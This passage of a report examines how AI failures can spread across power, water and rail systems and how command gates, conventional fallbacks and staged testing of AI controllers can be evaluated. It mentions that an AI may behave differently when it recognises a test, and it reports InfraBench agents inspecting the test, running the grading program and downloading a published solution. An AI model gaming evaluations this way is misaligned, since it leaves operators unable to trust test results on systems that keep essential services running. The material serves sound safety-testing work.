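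The transmission operators' voice links kept working during the blackout, but those of some local grid companies and generators failed, which the panel lists among the causes of delay in restoring power. This was an escalating failure, because the blackout had disrupted communications needed to end it. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup for voice links and data between grid operators and key generators, independent of public networks. A working group of the Portuguese parliament wants at least 72 hours of backup energy for critical infrastructure in general, according to Lisboeta News' *Blackout* (2026). Batteries that last half an hour, or even eight hours, fall far short of both recommendations.

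### Failing together without a physical link

AI adds another route for failures to spread between sectors. A water utility in one country and a railway in another may share no cables or pipes, yet use the same model, cloud provider or update channel. Thapa and colleagues, at the Australian science agency CSIRO, call this common-mode exposure. The supply chain they describe includes training data, model weights, software libraries, hardware and cloud services, and a fault in any of them can reach several operators at once.

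In the input-output model, such a fault appears in c, the direct losses, and not in A. Suppose a bad update directly costs power, water and rail 10% of their output each. With the same weights as before, the results are

| Sector | Only power loses 10% directly | All three lose 10% directly |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 10.4% | 11.5% |
| Water | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Rail | 8.3% | 19.2% |

A map of cables and pipes would not explain the second column. Utilities relying on it would also expect too much help from their neighbours, since a neighbour with the same supplier could be having problems at the same time.

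The closest well-documented case involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks in many countries lost systems they relied on. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Pendleton and colleagues also cite several large cloud outages as evidence that relying on a handful of companies is dangerous. They expect AI to increase this reliance.

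There is less evidence on how failures involving AI spread between systems. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, only 23 dealt with failures that spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. They call the evidence sparse, partly because this spread is hard to observe. Their main examples are plausible but hypothetical. In one, an attacker corrupts an AI's demand forecast, the grid operator dispatches the wrong amount of power, and relays then disconnect equipment in a cascade. In another, AI protection systems at neighbouring sites react to each other and amplify a disturbance.

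Thapa and colleagues also argue that AI could make a cascade faster. Physical failures can take hours to spread, as when tanks empty, while linked software can pass on a bad decision before anyone reviews it. The Iberian grid collapsed in seconds without AI, so the added speed matters most for water and transport, where operators are used to having more time.

Buying from several suppliers doesn't remove this risk, because separate AI systems can share weaknesses. The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announces a report on these weaknesses with Zurich Insurance Group. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) lists common infrastructure and data among them. For example, two vendors' pump controllers might both call the same language model in the same data centre.

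A utility can ask its vendors which models and cloud regions they use, but Thapa and colleagues note that tools for listing an AI system's components are still immature. Such a list also shows only where the components come from, not whether they behave safely.

Staggering updates is probably the most practical protection. If three of 30 utilities install an update first and the others wait two weeks, a fault that appears in that time reaches only three utilities instead of all 30. The wait would not catch a fault that appears only in a heatwave, so each utility still needs a fallback that doesn't use the updated model. Neighbouring utilities that rely on each other for emergency water or power should avoid updating in the same week.

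### Data centres as loads on the grid

The data centres that run AI are also large customers of the grid. They used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Krejsa's *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future* describes the demand they are creating as unprecedented.

The size of data centres matters most when many of them respond to a fault in the same way. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia made the voltage dip six times in 82 seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, found that data centres in the area switched to their own backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid almost at once. Many of the centres had protection that counts voltage dips and switches to backup power after several in a short time. Staff then had to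 reconnect these centres to the grid manually.

The voltage rose because the lines were suddenly carrying less power, and operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment. This resembles the start of the Iberian collapse, though here the grid stayed stable. The frequency rose only slightly because the grid of eastern North America is very large. On the 50 GVA grid in the earlier example, losing 1,500 MW of demand would raise the frequency by about 0.19 Hz per second.

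Each data centre's buffer protected its own service, but together the buffers disturbed the power supply for everyone else. Grid operators can reduce this risk by requiring large data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips and to reconnect gradually after longer ones.

If a grid uses AI from a data centre that it also powers, the two form a loop. Suppose power depends on the AI with a weight of 0.2, and the AI on power with a weight of 0.5. Adding this loop to the first worked example gives

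q_power = 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.04 − 0.1) ≈ 0.35

so the storm costs the power sector about 35% of its output instead of 31%. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present adoption of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and argue that changes will become harder and more expensive once AI is built in. The 0.5 depends mostly on the data centre's batteries and generators, which the grid operator doesn't control. The operator can reduce the 0.2 by keeping a conventional controller ready, and with a weight of zero the extra loss disappears.

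## How the two properties are tested

A conventional controller makes a grid less dependent on its AI only if the controller works when the operator switches to it. Tests can check this in advance, as well as whether a gate stops harmful commands, but any single score can make a poor design look good.

### What to measure

The most direct measure of continuity is service retained, the share of demand that the system met during the test:

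service retained = ∫ min(q_delivered, q_demanded) dt ÷ ∫ q_demanded dt

If a town with steady demand has no water for one hour, 95.8% of the day's demand is still met. A supply that runs 4.2% short all day gives the same figure, though few customers would notice the shortfall. A tester should therefore also report the lowest level of service and how long it lasted, and compare them with the defined minimum.

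Other measures need a counterpart for similar reasons.

| Measure | How a bad design can score well | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Service retained | A short total outage barely lowers the average | Lowest level of service, and for how long |
| Time to transfer control | An oversensitive monitor switches quickly but too often | Unnecessary transfers |
| Time in degraded mode | The plant goes back to a faulty AI within a minute | Repeat transfers to the fallback |
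| Recovery time | The clock stops when the pumps restart, with the tank still empty | Reserves left at that moment |
| Unsafe-release rate | The gate refuses everything | False-refusal rate |
| False-refusal rate | The gate releases everything | Unsafe-release rate |
| Delay | The average is short, but a few commands arrive too late | Longest delay, with late commands counted as refused |
| Known paths around the gate | Nobody looked for any | Routes tried, and writes missing from the gate's log |

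The unsafe-release rate is the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate releases, and the false-refusal rate is the share of safe commands that it refuses. If an AI proposes 1,000 commands and 50 are unsafe, the first rate is calculated from those 50 and the second from the other 950.

| Gate | Unsafe-release rate | False-refusal rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases everything | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 950 (0%) | 95.0% |
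| Refuses everything | 0 of 50 (0%) | 950 of 950 (100%) | 5.0% |
| Checks each command | 2 of 50 (4%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 97.9% |

The last column shows why overall accuracy is a poor summary. A gate that does nothing is 95% accurate because most commands are safe.

*NOMOS* (2026) tested a gate for AI agents on simulated airline and retail tasks, and checked whether the gate reduced violations just by keeping the agent from acting. The agent made as many writes with the gate as without it in the retail tasks, but only a third as many in the airline tasks. With the gate, about 48% of simulations in each set of tasks completed the task without a violation.

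The study also checked which actions the gate would have refused in ungated runs that had completed their task. An AI judge considered 21 of 43 refusals wrong in the airline runs and 36 of 66 in the retail runs. Successful runs probably contain more correct actions than other runs, so the gate's refusals may be more accurate in general. A utility could run the same test on its operators' recorded commands, most of which a good gate should release.

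To look for paths around the gate, testers should try to change a harmless setpoint by every route they can find, including vendors' remote connections, engineers' laptops and the local panel. They should then compare the PLC's own record of changes with the gate's log. Rafy's gate makes its log hard to alter by including in each entry a number calculated from the previous one, so changing an old entry would invalidate all later ones. But a write that bypasses the gate leaves no entry, so the comparison with the PLC is still necessary. CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI under an identity distinct from those of users and machines, which would make unexplained writes easier to trace.

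### How many trials are enough

If a gate releases unsafe commands at a true rate p, the chance that it stops N of them in a row is (1 − p)^N. After N trials without a failure, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%. This gives an upper bound of

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Observing no failures in 500 trials therefore puts an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula at 90% confidence and needs about 45 runs without a failure to show that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time. The number of trials needed grows quickly when the target is strict or when failures occur.

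| Failures seen | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 | 78,000 |

A tester also has to count only the trials that could have produced the failure. Rafy's gate released no unsafe commands in 500 trials under attack, and Rafy gives a 95% interval of 0 to 0.76%, using a slightly different method. But only 421 of those trials contained an unsafe command, so the upper bound on the unsafe-release rate is 3 ÷ 421, or about 0.7%.

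At the pumping station in the earlier example, the AI sends 50 commands a day and 2% are unsafe, or 365 a year. A gate with an unsafe-release rate of 0.7% would let through two or three of these every year. To show that the gate releases fewer than one unsafe command every ten years, the utility would need to test it on about 11,000 unsafe commands without it releasing any. The AI would take 30 years to propose that many, so testers have to create them.

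*CORE-RL* suggests starting with a few trials and adding more only while the target still looks achievable. This saves time on a system that is clearly failing, but the testers have to set the stopping rule beforehand. If they check the result after every trial and stop as soon as it looks good enough, they will pass too many bad gates.

The formula also assumes independent trials. Five hundred runs on nearly identical winter evenings may amount to only a few independent tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found this problem in AI companies' own safety reports. One zero result from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used directly in the formula as a count of independent trials. A reported "0%" without the number of trials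 is even less useful, because it may have been rounded down.

Comparing two designs takes fewer trials if both face the same faults. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) is a plan for testing AI agents that operate networks by replaying each fault under different levels of control and examining the cases where the outcomes differ. Suppose a utility replays 200 faults with and without a gate, and the outcome is the same in 180. Of the other 20 faults, 17 damage only the ungated plant and three damage only the gated one. If the gate made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the gate helps, but the three cases in which it did harm deserve as much attention.

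Testing for very rare failures may take more trials than is practical. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that, for any limit on the number of trials, there is a failure rate below which a clean result provides no useful evidence of safety. Adding more kinds of test may also help little if an AI recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. This is another reason to rely on a simple gate and fallback, which can't recognise a test.

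### Trials that resemble real operation

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical guarantees for AI agents depend on assumptions about how well test results carry over to real use, and the tests don't check those assumptions. A pump controller that passes 30,000 trials in mild weather could still fail when a valve freezes.

The mix of trials can greatly change a result. Xia's meter check refused 56% of safe requests very close to the voltage limit but only 1% of those well away from it. If 5% of a utility's requests were very close to the limit and the rest were well away from it, the overall false-refusal rate would be just under 4%. If half were very close, it would be over 28%. Testers should therefore report results for each group separately and weight them by how often each kind of request occurs at the plant.

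Air traffic control is a useful model for choosing trials because it already has formal tests for people. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) assesses AI agents against the regulated criteria for trainee controllers, such as whether they detect and resolve their own errors. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which covers a simulation of UK airspace, uses one set of trainee exercises to develop an agent and a separate set to assess it. An agent tuned on the same exercises used to assess it may pass without being able to handle anything new. A utility could likewise withhold some past incidents from the AI's developers and use them only for the final test.

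A standard set of exercises covers fewer situations than real operation. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) treats the trainee exercises as a complement to broader tests on real traffic. The simulation runs about 50 times faster than real time for a single sector of airspace, so 30,000 one-hour trials would take about 25 days on one computer.

### From simulation to a live plant

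CISA and its partners recommend that operators test first on infrastructure built for testing, where simple models allow quick changes. They recommend moving next to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop, and testing on the live plant only after that. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real PLC controls a simulated plant. The PLC receives the voltages that real sensors would send, and its outputs drive simulated pumps and valves.

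Before giving the AI write access, a utility could add a period of shadow operation, in which the AI reads live data but its commands go only to a log.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The AI and the gate's software | Wrong rules, or a fallback that can't meet demand |
| Hardware in the loop | The PLC, the network and the gate's computer as well | Late messages, wrong units, or a transfer that disturbs the loop |
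| Shadow operation | Live readings and demand | Missing data, or too many refusals |
| Limited production | One working station, with staff on site | Worn valves, slow pumps, or operators who ignore alarms |

Simulation is the only stage that can provide tens of thousands of trials. At 10 minutes each, 30,000 hardware tests would take 208 days of continuous running. Hardware tests are better for measuring delays and checking the most dangerous cases from the simulation. Virtual controllers are faster, but CISA and its partners suggest them only where testers don't need to model physical effects.

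Each stage can overturn the result of the one before. The delivery robot described earlier stayed within its 1-metre limit in a simple simulation, but strayed more than 11 metres on a physical course with the same settings. In shadow operation, the plant responds to the existing controller and never to the AI, so the test can't show what happens after the AI's first command, when the AI has to deal with the results of its own decision.

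Limited production provides little statistical evidence. In 90 days, the AI at the pumping station would send 4,500 commands, of which about 90 would be unsafe. Even if the gate stopped them all, its unsafe-release rate could still be as high as 3.3%. This stage is mainly useful for checking whether the earlier tests used realistic demand, delays and equipment. If they didn't, the utility should correct the simulation and repeat the trials before giving the AI more stations.

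In July 2026, the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER (2026), announced Stormbreaker, a testbed that covers part of this work. It is used to test language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. CESER developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, building on Mjölnir, a testbed CESER launched in April that lets utilities and vendors upload an AI model and measure how well it withstands attacks.

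CESER argues that a fixed set of test questions can fail to predict how an AI will perform in a changing plant, because performance also depends on the AI's instructions, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker lets a tester change one of these at a time and measure the effect. It can also make a scenario harder until the model fails. A water utility might begin with one failed pump, then add a false pressure reading and then a lost data link.

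*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests testing other variations, including tools that time out, renamed data fields and paraphrased instructions. These matter in a plant, where a vendor's update might rename a sensor. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five models, four sets of instructions and three sets of tools make 60 combinations, and showing a failure rate below 0.1% for each would take 180,000 clean trials in total. A utility would do better to choose one combination, test it thoroughly and prevent unplanned changes to it.

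CESER's announcement gives no results and doesn't mention testing a gate or a fallback. Finding the point at which a model fails would still help a utility set the threshold for switching away from it.

### A shared framework for power, rail and air traffic

AI4REALNET, an EU research project with a budget of about €4 million, tests AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and uses three open-source simulators, Grid2Op for power, Flatland for rail and BlueSky for air traffic.

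*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* compares how operators make decisions in the project's three sectors. It found that the decisions and the criteria for judging an AI assistant were similar, especially between rail and air traffic, but that the effects of a decision were mostly specific to each sector. The similarities support using common measures such as recovery time. Each sector still needs its own definition of harm, because a two-minute delay that is trivial for a train is far too long for a grid that has lost a power station.

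*Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published on the EU's research website CORDIS, describes an evaluation framework with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The indicators include measures of the AI's performance and of operators' workload and trust. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two validation campaigns. In each sector, software called a perturbation agent simulates failures and cyberattacks to test how the AI responds.

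For grid congestion, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos defined measures of robustness and resilience in a 2025 paper (listed among the project's publications in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*). Their perturbation agents change the readings the AI receives but not the simulated grid. Robustness is how little the AI's decisions and performance change under this disturbance, and resilience is how well it recovers after its performance drops.

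An AI can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Suppose two agents normally score 100 for keeping power lines within their limits, and both receive false readings. The first drops to 90 and stays there for 24 hours, losing 240 point-hours. The second drops to 60 but is back at 100 after 20 minutes, losing about 13. The first is more robust and the second more resilient. The second looks much better on total loss, unless a score of 60 means that a line has already tripped. An evaluation therefore needs to check whether each agent maintained the minimum service as well.

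Changing only the AI's readings makes it clear that any drop in performance comes from the AI. But this test leaves out physical faults, such as a broken line. It also leaves out the gate, and a gate with its own measurements might have blocked the bad commands. A full test would include the gate and also disturb the grid itself.

The published results mostly cover performance. CORDIS reports that an AI trained to imitate good switching decisions outperformed agents trained by reinforcement learning, but it gives no recovery times. The project's resilience tests could be more informative for utilities if the final results include them.

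Some follow-up work appeared in 2026. In *AINETUS*, Bessa (2026) presented a platform that combines the project's grid software, including a tool meant to predict when an AI agent will fail. Such a warning could give a fallback more time to take over. The team planned to integrate the components at the French grid operator RTE in April 2026 and to publish releases until March 2027. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026), which acknowledges the project's support, applies reinforcement learning to rescheduling trains.

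The three sectors share a framework but are simulated separately, so a power cut in Grid2Op doesn't stop a train in Flatland. Bessa describes the rail work as outside the new platform but relevant to future collaboration between sectors.

### Unfinished work after a repair

The length of a test also affects what it finds. Malik tested a grid controller with a safety layer in Grid2Op and stopped each run after 200 time steps, or earlier if the grid collapsed. A controller that kept the grid running for 200 steps but left it with no reserve could score as well on this measure as one that left it in good condition.

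In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked what AI agents left behind after a repair. They gave 18 combinations of agent software and model three attempts at each of 12 tasks on computing infrastructure, such as recovering a crashed server or repairing a storage system. The checks fell into three groups.

| Type of check | Passed | Possible equivalent at a pumping station |
|---|---|---|
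| The system works | 91.5% (1,276 of 1,395) | The pumps deliver water |
| The repair lasts | 80.9% (131 of 162) | The settings survive a restart of the PLC |
| The agent has cleaned up | 38.9% (189 of 486) | Alarms are on again, and temporary bypasses are closed |

The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it isn't a general rate for AI agents. In one task, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, a server had lost its trusted identity after a rebuild. Many agents got data flowing again but left the incident marked as open, and only one attempt in 54 closed it. Some agents repaired the server's identity but made a neighbouring machine unreachable in the process.

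An agent at a pumping station might raise the pressure limit to get the pumps running and then fail to lower it. This could be more dangerous than leaving an incident report open, because the next fault could burst a pipe. A test that ended once the town had water would still record a success. Testers should therefore restart the controllers after each recovery, compare all settings with the approved ones, and then introduce a second fault.

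The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with its Claude Code software, completed 28 of 36 attempts perfectly and had at least one perfect attempt on 10 of the 12 tasks. The share of perfect attempts is the relevant figure for a utility, because the town's water supply depends on the first attempt.

InfraBench had no gate, and the agents had full administrator rights. An AI reviewer flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands as risky, though the review didn't cover every attempt. Twenty-two of those were attempts to inspect the test itself. One agent ran the grading program, and another twice downloaded a published solution. Testers of an AI for power or water should therefore keep the answers and the scoring software on a computer the AI can't reach.

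### Linking sectors in one test

Engineers can test whether a failure spreads by linking separate simulators, which is called co-simulation. Each sector keeps its own detailed model, and the models exchange results as they run. *Interoperability of Electric Drive Models using HELICS* (2026) describes HELICS, a common tool for this. Each simulator requests each advance in time, and a central program grants the request only when the necessary data have arrived in the right order.

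Suppose a power model disconnects a feeder at 14:00. It passes the loss of power to the water model, which stops the pumps and starts to drain the tank. The rail model switches its signals to batteries. If the loss of water would also force a power station to reduce its output, the power and water models can exchange values several times at 14:00 until their results agree, before either advances to a later time.

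A simulation's time steps need to be short enough to capture the failure being tested. A grid can collapse in seconds, while *Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks* (2026) simulates water networks in steps of 15 minutes. Those steps are short enough for a draining tank, but a five-minute power cut could fall between two of them or count as 15 minutes. The study follows each pump failure for 48 hours and requires a pressure of 20 metres of water, or about 2 bar. A window this long can show when service first returns and whether it stays restored.

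Linked models can reveal large effects that a test scoring only the grid would miss. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites a simulation in which power cuts from a hurricane reduced the resilience of a drinking-water system by nearly 50%. In another, placing small generators near the pumping stations raised water-system resilience by about 13%.

Physical testbeds can check some of the assumptions in these models. The iTrust centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) has a small power grid called EPIC, a water treatment plant called SWaT and a water distribution network called WaDi. According to SUTD's *Electric Power and Intelligent Control (EPIC)*, an upgrade lets the grid supply both water testbeds at once, so that researchers can study cascading effects. The treatment plant feeds water into the distribution network. A grid fault can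 therefore spread through real pumps and controllers to the water supply, and tests may reveal a pump that fails to restart or a relay that trips too early.

A small testbed has small tanks, though, and engineers can't use a tank that empties in ten minutes to test whether a repair crew would arrive within four hours. SUTD also lists a maritime testbed at the centre, but no railway testbed. Engineers could connect a simulated railway to the physical grid and water plant, as in a hardware-in-the-loop test.

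### Worked illustration: one feeder, three services

The figures in this example are invented. On a hot afternoon, a power line is overloaded, and an AI proposes disconnecting a feeder that carries 6 MW. The gate has data only about the grid. It allows up to 10 MW of load shedding, and its list of critical customers includes the hospital but nobody on this feeder. The command passes every check, and the overload disappears.

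The feeder also supplies a pumping station, whose tank holds four hours of water, and a signalling centre, whose batteries can run the signals for two hours before the trains have to stop.

| Length of the cut | Power-only score | Town without water | Railway without signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| 3 hours | Safe | 0 | 1 hour |
| 5 hours | Safe | 1 hour | 3 hours |

The gate makes no unsafe releases when the grid is tested alone, but in a joint test, releasing a three-hour cut is unsafe because it stops the trains for an hour. The right decision depends on how long the cut will last, which isn't in the command.

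The test should continue after the power returns, because the backups take hours to recover. If the town draws 300 m³ an hour, its four-hour tank holds 1,200 m³ when full. After a three-hour cut it has 300 m³ left, and with a surplus of 60 m³ an hour it needs 15 hours to refill. The signalling battery is empty and takes, say, 8 hours to recharge. If the AI disconnects the feeder again four hours after the power returns, the tank has enough water for 1.8 hours and the battery has enough power for one. A second three-hour cut would leave the town without water for over an hour and the railway without signals for two.

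| Measure | Power | Water | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without service, first cut | 3 hours on this feeder | 0 | 1 hour |
| Reserve left when power returns | Not applicable | 1 hour | 0 |
| Time to rebuild the reserve | Not applicable | 15 hours | 8 hours |
| Time without service, second cut | 3 hours on this feeder | 1.2 hours | 2 hours |

Refusing the command could be worse. If the overloaded line trips and everyone it supplies loses power for six hours, the railway has no signals for four hours and the town has no water for two. A joint test must therefore also score what happens after a refusal. A better gate might allow the cut for at most 90 minutes and then move it to another feeder, if the tank and battery were full at the start. The gate would need up-to-date readings from the water utility and the railway, and the test should include the loss of those readings.

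### How little work tests everything together

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested an AI, a gate and several linked sectors together. *Cascading Failures in Interconnected Power to Water Networks* simulates how a spreading power failure causes water shortages, and *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) does similar work for power and communications, but neither includes an AI controller or a gate.

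| Work | AI proposes commands | Gate or safety layer | Sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafy | No, random choice | Yes | Power |
| Malik | Yes | Yes | Power |
| Xia | Yes | Yes | Power |
| AI4REALNET | Yes | Varies | Power, rail and air traffic, tested separately |
| *Cascading Failures in Interconnected Power to Water Networks* | No | No | Power and water, linked |
| *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* | No | No | Power and communications, linked |

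Thapa and colleagues raise research questions about failures that spread from energy to water and communications. They also ask when AI amplifies such failures instead of dampening them, and when a protective AI makes them worse. A joint test could start to answer these questions by running the same faults with the AI alone, the AI and a gate, and conventional control.

The software for a first attempt already exists. Grid2Op, Flatland and a widely used water simulator all run in Python, which HELICS supports. Realistic data may be harder to get. A grid operator would need the tank levels, battery lives and restart times of other companies, and those companies may not have measured them or may prefer to keep them secret.
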